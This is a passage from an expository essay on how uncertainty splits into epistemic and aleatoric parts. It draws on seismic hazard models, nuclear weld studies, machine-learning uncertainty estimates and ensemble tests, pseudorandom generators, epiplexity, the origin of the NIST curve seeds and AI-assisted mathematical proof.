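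Later work measured how far the split moves in models of earthquake ground motion. According to *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021), modelling the repeatable effects of the site reduces the aleatoric variance by about 30%. Also modelling the effects of the earthquake's source and the waves' path brings the total reduction to 60 to 70%. *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (2021) describes data from Taiwan in which modelling all three reduced the aleatoric standard deviation by about 40%. That is a reduction of about 64% in variance, which is within the range for California. Path effects contributed most in Taiwan, followed by site effects.

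At a site with no records, this variance becomes epistemic, and the total variance should stay about the same. Modelers use this as a check on their work. Records of earthquakes at the site can then reduce the epistemic variance.

The move matters most for rare, strong shaking. If the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, then under the ergodic assumption an earthquake has a 1 in 740 chance, at any site, of exceeding the prediction by more than three pooled standard deviations. With the 40% smaller standard deviation, the chance of exceeding the same level is 1 in 3.5 million at a site whose repeatable effects are average, and about 1 in 100 at a site whose repeatable effects are two standard deviations above average. The pooled figure is correct as an average over sites, but someone who relied on it to build a reactor at either of these sites could badly misjudge the risk.

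### When the label changes a decision

Labeling uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric makes no difference to a single bet. The National Research Council panel pointed out that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss and after it, as long as the coin is still covered. But Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that engineers who mislabel it may overlook this dependence.

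Suppose a machine has two parts, each with a 10% probability of failing. The failures may be independent, or one unknown design defect may cause both.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| A given part fails | 10% | 10% |
| Both parts fail | 1% | 10% |
| At least one part fails | 19% | 10% |

A shared defect makes the machine ten times more likely to fail if the second part is a backup, but less likely to fail if the machine needs both parts to work. Tests of a single part cannot distinguish these cases.

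In an intermediate case, two parts share an unknown failure rate but are otherwise independent, like two tosses of the same coin. The probability that both fail is then 0.1² plus the epistemic variance. The total variance for one part is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so if a third of it is epistemic, the probability is 0.01 + 0.03 = 4%.

The decision depends on the shared cause, not on whether the uncertainty is called epistemic or aleatoric. A flood that destroys both parts would have the same effect as the hidden defect, though most engineers would attribute the flood to chance. Calling an uncertainty epistemic is still useful because it prompts engineers to ask what else the same unknown fact would affect.

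The panel described another case in which the split can matter. The estimated hazard at a site may rise after a building is finished, and the owner may then have to strengthen the building at great expense. A fall in the estimate would save much less. A builder should therefore consider how far the estimate might move during the building's lifetime, even if the present mean is acceptable. That depends on how much uncertainty new knowledge might resolve in that time, which may be much less than the whole epistemic part.

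In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested how much relabelling uncertainties could alter the conclusions of a nuclear safety study. They modelled a weld in a reactor's cooling pipes. Corrosion can crack the weld, and they wanted to know what pressure it would withstand after 60 years. Their physical model was largely deterministic, but many of its inputs were uncertain, such as the stress that welding leaves in the metal. They ran eight versions, from one with all the main inputs classified as aleatoric to one with all of them classified as epistemic.

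Each version used two nested loops. The outer loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs. For each set, the inner loop drew 3,000 sets of values for the aleatoric inputs, which gave 9 million failure pressures per version. When the researchers pooled each version's results, the distributions were virtually identical across versions, and about 17% of the simulated welds had cracked right through.

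They then averaged the pressures within each inner loop and took as a cautious figure the pressure that this average would exceed with 95% probability. The figure differed by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. Whether the stress from welding was labelled aleatoric or epistemic had a particularly large effect. If it is aleatoric, the inner loop averages over it, so the averages barely differ. If it is epistemic, each average is calculated for a different possible stress, and the low averages reduce the cautious figure.

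Unwin and colleagues concluded that studies which keep the distinction need a better basis for assigning the labels. Their weld model was simplified, and for several inputs they assumed a range of 10% either side of a published value, so the 30 megapascals may not be typical. But the reason for the difference is general, since only the cautious figure depends on the labels, and the pooled result does not use them. An owner asking about one existing weld should probably treat its stress as fixed but unknown, while a manufacturer asking about thousands of future welds has reason to treat much of the uncertainty as variation between welds.

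### Error from too simple a model

Hydrologists could have the rain gauge and still use it badly. Suppose an outcome follows the curve y = x² plus noise with a variance of 0.01, and x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. An observer who can fit only straight lines has unlimited data. The best line is flat, at a height of ⅓. For any fitted function f, the average squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

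The first term on the right is the noise, 0.01. The second is the error from using the wrong shape, which is 0.089 for this line. About 90% of the total error of 0.099 comes from the model, and no amount of data will remove that part as long as the observer uses only straight lines.

The two schools that Kirchhof and colleagues describe disagree about whether the model's error, 0.089, is aleatoric. One school counts all the leftover error as aleatoric, which gives 0.099. Some of its members require epistemic uncertainty to vanish with unlimited data, so they have to class the model's error as aleatoric. The other school counts only the noise, which gives 0.01. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the larger figure is dangerous in practice, because someone who considers an error irreducible may never try a better model.

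Hüllermeier and Waegeman count error from the model class as epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues do too, and they call it systematic to distinguish it from statistical error, which more data can remove. A badly adjusted scale produces a similar error, which weighing the same bag a thousand times will not correct.

Common methods for estimating the split tend to count this error as aleatoric, whatever their users intend. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) explains why. These methods usually measure epistemic uncertainty by how much plausible models disagree. With enough data, all the straight lines agree, so the measured epistemic part is close to zero. If a model also learns the size of the noise, its noise estimate includes its own errors, which makes the aleatoric part too large.

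Heiss and colleagues consider the dispute less serious, because the two definitions agree once the model class is expressive enough. Large neural networks can approximate practically any function, so they can in principle bring the 0.089 close to zero. This answers the objection when data are unlimited and training is ideal. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that with limited data, a flexible class leaves more doubt about which of its functions is right. Moving from lines to networks may therefore replace an error the observer cannot see with epistemic uncertainty the observer can at least try to measure.

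The definition of aleatoric uncertainty as what remains once the relevant probabilities are known supports the smaller figure, because the line-fitter does not know the probabilities at each x, however much data it has. This observer still *attributes* 0.099 to chance. Anyone who plots the errors can see the mistake, since the line is always too high in the middle and too low at the ends. Similarly, an agent that only counted heads could not see the alternating coin's pattern.

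### Better hurricane forecasts

Real forecasters don't know the true curve, so they often learn how much of their error was avoidable only when somebody builds a better model. Forecasts of hurricane tracks, for example, have become much more accurate over the years, even though their errors had seemed hard to avoid because small differences in the atmosphere grow quickly.

Suppose a new AI model made every error in a five-day track forecast 30% smaller. The mean squared error would fall by about half. If the observer is one who can run the new model, anyone who had attributed all of the old forecasts' mean squared error to chance would have been wrong about at least half of it.

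Some of the improvement might come from information as well as from the choice of model class, because a trained model also draws on the records of past weather it learned from. Either way, the errors could shrink without the atmosphere becoming less chaotic.

A forecast's average squared error is an upper limit on the aleatoric variance for an observer with the same information. Each better model lowers the limit, but we cannot tell from any of them how much further it will fall. The work on turbulence suggests that molecular noise would keep it above zero, though the forecast record alone is not enough to determine how close today's models are to that minimum.

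## Which data would reduce the uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data could remove. Young quotes the best-known version, from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, in which it can be "explained away given enough data". Researchers in the field usually measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, as in the standard decomposition, but Young proved that this measure and the definition can give opposite results.

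### A box with two buttons

Young's counterexample has two regions of data, which we can picture as two buttons on a box. Before sealing the box, somebody tossed a fair coin to set a hidden switch to 0 or 1.

1. The left button displays a fresh random digit, 0 or 1, on every press. The switch has no effect on it.
2. The right button always displays the switch's setting.
3. The observer knows how the box works, but all of its data come from the left button.
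4. It has to predict what the right button will display.

The observer gives each digit a probability of 50%, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. If the latent variable is the switch, someone who knew its setting would know the digit, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the whole bit. One press of the right button would remove that bit, but a million more presses of the left button would remove none of it, because they carry no information about the switch.

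Young's theorem is that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic under the first statement but would have to be aleatoric under the second, even though someone who knew the switch's setting would have no uncertainty.

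Many researchers would reply that they only meant reducible *in principle*, by some data or other. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that somebody then has to specify which data. He divides uncertainty into three parts:

- *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the latent variable.
- More data from the same source would remove *sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty.
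- Only data from a different source would remove *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty.

Each observer in the table below makes a 50% prediction and has 1 bit of uncertainty in total.

| What the observer has to predict | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that it knows to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin with a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of heads, which it can keep tossing | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 |
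| The right button, if it displays the wrong digit one time in ten | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| The right button, if it is always correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The standard formula gives the two middle rows the same split, even though the observer with the coin should collect more data and the observer with the box should collect a different kind of data.

The contradiction holds exactly only if the observer never gets data from the other region. Suppose one press in a thousand, on average, lands on the right button, and that this button is always correct. The expected epistemic uncertainty is then 0.90 bits after 100 presses, 0.37 bits after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000. The textbook definition is correct in this case, but an observer who can make only 100 presses will hardly benefit.

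More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, the latent variable and the digit to predict are independent fair bits. Learning the latent bit wouldn't help predict the digit, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the two match. The observer still gives each value of the digit a 50% probability, but learning the latent bit would now reveal the digit, so the whole bit of uncertainty has become epistemic.

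Young found a milder version of this effect in a simulated curve-fitting problem, where the data could not show which of two kinds of curve was correct. At a point just outside the range of the data, the epistemic part rose by about 25% as the number of data points grew from 2 to 32.

### Several quantities with the same name

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use each of the two words for several different quantities. We can see them come apart in an invented example. An observer considers only biases from 0.7 to 1, all equally likely. It will learn from tosses of a fair coin, and somebody will then test it on a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Researchers have called each of these quantities aleatoric uncertainty:

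| Quantity | Bits per toss |
|---|---|
| Spread of the training data | 1 |
| Spread of the test data | 0.47 |
| Uncertainty of the observer's predictions after unlimited training data | 0.88 |
| Aleatoric term of the standard formula, before any tosses | 0.56 |

The third figure is 0.88 because the observer will settle on a bias of 0.7, the closest to the truth that it considers.

"Epistemic uncertainty" can likewise mean the mutual information, the uncertainty about a model's parameters, or the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. The mutual information in this example is 0.05 bits, but unlimited data would raise the observer's uncertainty about the next toss from 0.61 to 0.88 bits.

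This observer has a bad model, but even with a good model, the formula only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave. An observer who thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely expects 0.72 bits to remain. That is an average over the possible biases, and the actual amount will be 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads. Bickford Smith and colleagues point to earlier experiments with little data in which the formula was less accurate than assuming that data would remove all the uncertainty.

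The formula can still help choose data. In *active learning*, a model selects the examples that people should label next. Selecting them by mutual information worked better than by total uncertainty, even though total uncertainty was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. This is probably because mutual information is closer to how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next example, and active learning adds only a few examples at a time.

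*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that uncertainty about parameters can also persist when the predictions are settled. If two neurons in a network swap places along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. A network with more neurons than it needs can also divide one neuron's work among several in infinitely many ways. These arrangements all give the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is correct. In Young's box, by contrast, the uncertainty that persists is about the prediction itself.

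### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace "epistemic" and "aleatoric" with quantities based on an agent's decision. They measure the agent's uncertainty by the loss it expects from its best action. The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, after unlimited new data.

Four people might each have a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Each can toss their coin as often as they like before making a decision about one more toss.

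| Decision | Expected loss now | Expected loss after unlimited tosses | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a probability, with a logarithmic penalty | 1 | 0.469 | 53% |
| Give a number from 0 to 1, with a squared-error penalty | 0.25 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Guess heads or tails, and lose 1 if wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Decide whether to pay 1 for insurance against heads, which would otherwise cost 20 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

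The person in the last row should buy insurance whichever sort of coin it is, so finding out which would save her nothing. She has the same beliefs as the other three, and none of the four is making a mistake.

The reducible part of the uncertainty depends on the loss, how the agent learns, and how it gathers data. How it gathers data is close to Young's acquisition class, so Bickford Smith's team and Young reached a similar conclusion in different ways.

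### Certainly yes or certainly no

Suppose one learner is sure that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks these are equally likely. Another thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As calculated earlier, the first learner has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty as measured by mutual information, the highest possible value, and the second has only 0.28 bits.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, think the second learner should have the higher epistemic uncertainty, because it knows nothing about the coin while the first has ruled out all but two possibilities. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

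Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses are still plausible. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* explains that by this definition, the torn learner's epistemic uncertainty is close to the minimum. A third definition depends on how much training data lies near the case, so we can't apply it without a description of the data.

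However, Wimmer and colleagues set a requirement for good measures that supports mutual information here. They require that spreading out a learner's beliefs without changing their average should not reduce its epistemic uncertainty. We can turn the ignorant learner's beliefs into the torn learner's this way. For each bias θ, we move a share θ of its probability to a bias of 1 and the rest to a bias of 0. The average stays at 0.5, so the torn learner must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the ignorant one.

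The two definitions seem to measure different things, both worth knowing. Counting hypotheses measures how much is left to learn about the coin, while mutual information measures how much learning it would help predict the next toss. The torn learner could remove all of its uncertainty with a single toss, while the ignorant learner would still be somewhat unsure of the bias after ten. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about which learner has more "epistemic uncertainty", but a program that asks a human for help whenever its epistemic uncertainty is high will ask in different situations depending on the definition.

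### Estimates that rise and fall together

Researchers who agree on a definition still have to estimate the two parts for real neural networks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods whose output the standard formula can split. For each method, they ranked images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by aleatoric and by epistemic uncertainty. They then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, though the ICLR post gives 0.8 to 0.999. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

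Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are less common in ImageNet, so networks have fewer of them to train on. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, by comparing how much human annotators disagreed about each image with the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Errors in either measure would tend to lower this figure, so the true limit may be higher.

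They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimates, the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the distance of an image from the training images in the network's internal representation. The distance estimate was unrelated to the annotators' disagreement and was the best at detecting artificially corrupted images. But the researchers had tuned it on the same kind and level of corruption used in the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruption was more severe.

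de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. People's heights and weights are correlated, for example, so accurate measurements of them must be correlated too. A better test would be to give someone a heavy rucksack and check that their measured height stays the same. The corresponding tests for a network are to train it on less data, which should raise only the epistemic estimate, and to shuffle some of the labels, which should raise only the aleatoric one.

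None of the methods passed both tests consistently. The best result on ImageNet came from a *deep ensemble*, a group of networks that start with different random weights and learn from the same data. Its epistemic estimate behaved as it should, rising when the networks had less data and hardly responding to shuffled labels, with a correlation of 0.015. Its aleatoric estimate correctly responded to the labels, but it also responded to the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.947.

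Ensembles that started from a trained network did much worse and almost completely failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi's team also started from trained networks, which may explain some of the high correlations they found.

### Ensembles that agree

Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Young tested this on the box whose right button is wrong one time in ten, so the correct value was 0.531 bits. Each ensemble had eight small networks, which trained on a long series of boxes with newly set switches. The networks learned to predict the right button from the left button's digits alone.

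After 10 training steps, the networks' disagreement was about 0.33 bits. After 30,000 steps it was 0.0005 bits, roughly a thousandth of the correct value, because training had brought every network close to 50%, the best prediction for any new box. An ensemble would have given the correct value if half its members had predicted 1 with 90% probability and the other half with 10%. Testing the calibration would not reveal the problem, because over many boxes the right button displays 1 half the time.

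Young also proved that disagreement can be far too large. In a linear model with more weights than data points, the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined, and training never changes them from their random starting values. Doubling the spread of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new point, even though the data are the same. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 data points, the measured variance typically differed from the theoretical value by about 2%.

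These are small artificial problems, and Young expects ensembles in practice to fall between the two extremes. The ImageNet ensemble in de Jong and colleagues' tests suggests that disagreement can work reasonably well. But those tests varied only the amount of data from the same source, so they could not show whether disagreement misses mechanism-reducible uncertainty, the kind in Young's box.

### What the distinction can survive

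Poor estimators are weak evidence against the distinction. A bathroom scale that gave higher readings for taller people of the same weight would not show that height and weight are the same thing. In Young's experiments, the epistemic uncertainty had a definite value, which he could calculate exactly. Without that value, we could not say that the ensembles were wrong.

Defenders also have a definition that avoids Young's theorem. Heiss and colleagues, who stress what the competing views have in common, define epistemic uncertainty as not knowing the true probabilities for a given input, without mentioning further data. Under this definition, the bit of uncertainty about the right button is epistemic even if nobody ever gets to press it, like uncertainty about the coin at the bottom of the sea.

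A distinction like this can be a useful idealisation even if it is hard to measure. De Jong's team give the example of a program that cannot identify an object in a photograph. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the program, it should ask a person. If something blocks the view, a person looking at the same photograph could not help, so the program needs a new photograph. An engineer can design for both situations without a formula that separates them perfectly. Even the ICLR post, which criticises the strict division, would keep "epistemic" and "aleatoric" as rough terms, as long as people then say exactly what they mean.

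This reply seems right about the distinction, but it does not justify relying on the numbers that current methods produce. An engineer who trusted the ensemble in Young's experiment would conclude that almost nothing was left to learn, even though a few presses of the right button would have removed most of the epistemic uncertainty.

Young's theorem does count against the idea that some uncertainty is reducible in itself. Two observers may have the same records from the left button when only one of them can press the right button. The uncertainty is then reducible only for that observer, and neither can choose whether it is reducible for them. The epistemic part is still 1 bit for both if they use the same latent variable, because they have the same knowledge.

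The definition that Heiss and colleagues favour still needs true probabilities for each input. In the box, Young specified these probabilities. For photographs, Mucsányi's team had to use human annotators' votes instead, and annotators may disagree because a picture is ambiguous or because some of them do not recognise what it shows.

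## Randomness for observers with limited computing power

Two people may see exactly the same data, and one may be able to work out the answer completely while the other can get nothing useful from it. Programs that imitate randomness are the clearest example.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random number, its *seed*, into a much longer string of bits. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key. Anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce the whole string.

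Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. A test D is a program that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. A program G that turns k bits into n bits is a pseudorandom generator if every efficient test satisfies

|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(u) = 1)| < negl(k)

Here s is a random seed, u is a string of n fair coin tosses, and negl(k) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Equivalently, no efficient program can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing.

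Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. After the first few hundred bits, almost certainly only one seed fits the output. An observer with unlimited computing power could find that seed by trying them all, and then predict every later bit with certainty. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and trying a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. So the next bit has an entropy of 0 for the unlimited observer and 1 bit for everybody else, although they have all seen the same bits.

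Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes may be one, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If one-way functions don't exist, then for every generator some efficient program can tell its output from coin tosses, though people might never find that program. The definition of a pseudorandom generator concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so strictly it guarantees nothing about seeds of a fixed length, such as 128 bits.

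The standard decomposition does not handle this observer well. If Z is the seed, all of the uncertainty about the next bit is epistemic. But the formula uses the credences of an agent that averages correctly over every seed that fits the bits seen so far, and after a few hundred bits such an agent would no longer be uncertain. The formula therefore does not describe the 50% credence of an observer who cannot search the seeds. That credence is still sensible, because no efficient gambler could reliably win money from someone who bets at those odds.

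### Randomness without a particular observer

Mathematicians can also define randomness without referring to an observer's computing power. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while the shortest program for a string with no pattern has to contain practically the whole string.

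A string x of n bits is *c-random* if K(x) > n − c, which means that no program that outputs x is shorter than x by c bits or more. There are few short programs, so most strings are c-random. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for infinite sequences. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if there is a single number c for which all its beginnings are c-random. Equivalently, it passes every test of randomness that a computer could carry out with unlimited time. This definition solves von Mises's problem with rules that pick out only heads.

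Under these definitions, anyone can show that a finite string is not random by finding a short program for it, but it is almost never possible to prove that a string is random. Gregory Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its complexity is more than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Nearly all million-bit strings are far more complex than that, but nobody can prove this about any particular one.

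K(x) also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for long strings but may be larger than the length of a short one. Finzi and colleagues see an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101, but this is hard to defend for strings of only ten bits, because somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program prints the first string. Martin-Löf's definition doesn't help with short strings, since replacing the first million bits of a random infinite sequence with zeros leaves the sequence random.

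Kolmogorov complexity also describes a string, not the process that produced it. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, which is a string of low complexity. A generator's million-bit output has a complexity of at most 128 bits plus the length of the program, although no known test would reveal this. A short program can also compute the digits of π, but people whose computers are too slow to find the pattern can use such digits as if they were random.

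### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of the internet now uses for digital signatures and encryption. A published 160-bit seed determined part of each curve. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that gave secretly weak curves.

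Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known story about the seeds, in which the NSA's Jerry Solinas made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The people involved couldn't confirm it. According to Robinson's *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026), two NSA engineers had generated the seeds, and years later nobody could remember exactly how.

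In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic announced that their AI model Claude had found the answer. The engineers' program had given the computer's clock time to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and then tried each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program. For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program accepted the 1,842nd candidate.

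Anyone who did not know this method had to treat each seed as 160 unexplained bits. Someone who knew it had far fewer possibilities to consider, because 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds and specifying one takes about 26 bits. Valsorda adds 4 more bits in case the NSA could choose among the first 16 suitable candidates. Planting a weak curve by a technique other cryptographers had described would have taken about 70 bits of freedom, so he concludes that 30 would have been too few.

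The uncertainty had lasted for decades because observers had the wrong model class. They had mostly been trying to guess the sentence in the story about Solinas. They already had enough data and computing power, since the seeds were public, drand48 is a standard part of many computer systems, and an ordinary computer can search two years' worth of seconds.

The case also shows how convincing a short program can be. Valsorda's version reproduces ten published seeds, 1,600 bits in all, from six clock times. Those times and the seeds' positions in the output fit in fewer than 300 bits, and a wrong method would have practically no chance of producing even one of the seeds. The method gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda has found no good reason for the missing half, though he suggests that a bug may have rejected them.

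### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure that would change with the observer's computing budget. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and finishes within a time limit T. The best of them, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. They then define

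S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T, the *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure that an observer with this budget can use. H_T, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what remains random for that observer.

Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program that gives each face a probability of 50% is very short, but recording the tosses with it takes 10,000 bits. Adding perhaps 20 bits to the program to specify a probability of 0.9 for heads shortens the record to about 4,690 bits. Those 20 bits count as structure because they reduce the total length of the program and the record.

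Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an efficient observer, n bits of output from a pseudorandom generator have a time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε, where ε is the small advantage that the best efficient test can have. The epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, is at most a constant plus nε. A million bits generated from a 128-bit seed have an ordinary entropy of only 128 bits, but if ε is negligible, they have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits and practically no structure that the observer can learn.

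The same researchers also measured both quantities in an experiment with *cellular automata*. They started with a row of 64 cells, each randomly on or off. A fixed rule then updated every cell 48 times, based only on the cell's own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. Neural networks of the type used for language models had to predict the last row from the first, on a dataset of 100 million tokens.

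| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The networks soon predicted almost perfectly |
| 30 | High | Low | The networks made no progress |
| 54 | Medium | High | The networks kept improving slowly |

The first row completely determines the last under all three rules, so someone who knew the rule and could apply it would have no uncertainty. Applying it takes only 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates, which any laptop can do in a moment. The result for rule 30 therefore shows a limit on what these networks could learn, not on what anyone could calculate with the same computing budget. Finzi and colleagues searched only neural networks because nobody can search all programs. Their measurements are upper limits on the entropy, and a short program that simulated rule 30 would bring it down to zero.

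For an observer with limited computing power, the order in which it learns things can also matter. In another experiment with rule 30, using eight updates, a network learned to predict the last row from the first as well as possible, but its predictions of the first row from the last stayed worse than the data allowed. The researchers proved a general version of this for one-way functions that give each input a different output. An efficient observer is less uncertain in total if it predicts the input and then the output than if it predicts them in the opposite order.

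With ordinary entropy, the total for Y and Z is the same in either order, so Z carries as much information about Y as Y does about Z. The standard decomposition uses this amount to measure epistemic uncertainty. If the two directions give different amounts, someone has to choose which one to use.

Finzi and colleagues expect that a larger computing budget will usually raise epiplexity and lower time-bounded entropy, so some apparent noise would count as structure for an observer with more computing power. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) compares epiplexity with an earlier measure, predictive V-information, under which computation can also make more of the data's information usable.

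Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are not the same as epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, and it stays the same after the observer has learned that structure, whereas epistemic uncertainty falls. Time-bounded entropy counts a pseudorandom generator's output in the same way as coin tosses, though not knowing the seed is a lack of knowledge by any ordinary standard. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) comes close to equating the two pairs. Its example is a risk model that has to learn the rules of a deterministic market-crisis simulation by observing it, which would be unnecessary if the model had the simulator's code.

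### Doubt that thought alone removes

Someone unsure whether the 10,000th binary digit of π is 0 or 1 can find out by calculation alone. *It's all in your head* (2026) classes this uncertainty as epistemic, and uncertainty about the output of a generator connected to a source of entropy as aleatoric. That seems right, but standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the digit. A coherent agent has to give every provable statement a probability of 1, so the digit has zero entropy for it even before anyone calculates it. Someone who gives each value a probability of 50% can lose money for certain, but only to a gambler who has calculated the digit.

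The choice of Z matters here as much as it did for the coin under a hand. If Z is the digit itself, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. But someone who has to bet on many distant digits and cannot calculate them might treat them as exchangeable. People have computed enough digits to know that about half are 1s, so this person would attribute almost all of the uncertainty about each new digit to chance.

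To cover this case, Young's classification would need another category for uncertainty that computing alone can remove. Its existing categories concern uncertainty that new data would remove. Here, more digits of π from the same part of the number would not help, and neither would data from a different source, unless that source gave the answer.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a single statement, so nobody could bet on it repeatedly. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), it tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. It also amounts to a claim that all solutions of a certain kind to one equation lie on a single line. There are infinitely many of these solutions, and *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that mathematicians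 had checked more than 12 trillion of them and found them all on the line.

It is hard to say how confident this evidence should have made anyone. Suppose an agent treated the solutions like tosses of a coin, with a uniform prior over the coin's bias. It would be almost certain that the next solution lies on the line, but it would give only a 50% probability to the next 12 trillion all lying there, and zero probability to every solution lying there, as the hypothesis claims. Mathematicians who believed the hypothesis had other reasons, but they also knew of patterns in the primes that hold for every number anyone has checked but are known to fail eventually.

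On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified the proof (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

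The earlier uncertainty was epistemic, since the hypothesis was true all along. But before the proof, nobody knew whether thought could remove the uncertainty, because the hypothesis might have been true but impossible to prove. Even then, few people removed it by thinking, because nobody could read 17 million lines in a day. Most mathematicians relied on reports of what the checking programs found, much as they would for an experiment.

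### Forecasts that pass a class of tests

If an observer's limits can make a deterministic process look random, it may be better to set aside what the process is really like. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask only whether a particular class of tests can distinguish a forecaster's predictions from reality.

Suppose a program gives each patient i a probability of dying within a year. For every patient there is a real outcome o* and a simulated outcome õ, which somebody produces by tossing a coin with the program's probability for that patient. The forecasts satisfy outcome indistinguishability if every test A in the class obeys

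|P(A(i, o*) = 1) − P(A(i, õ) = 1)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small permitted error. This is nearly the definition of a pseudorandom generator, with the real outcomes in place of the fair coin tosses.

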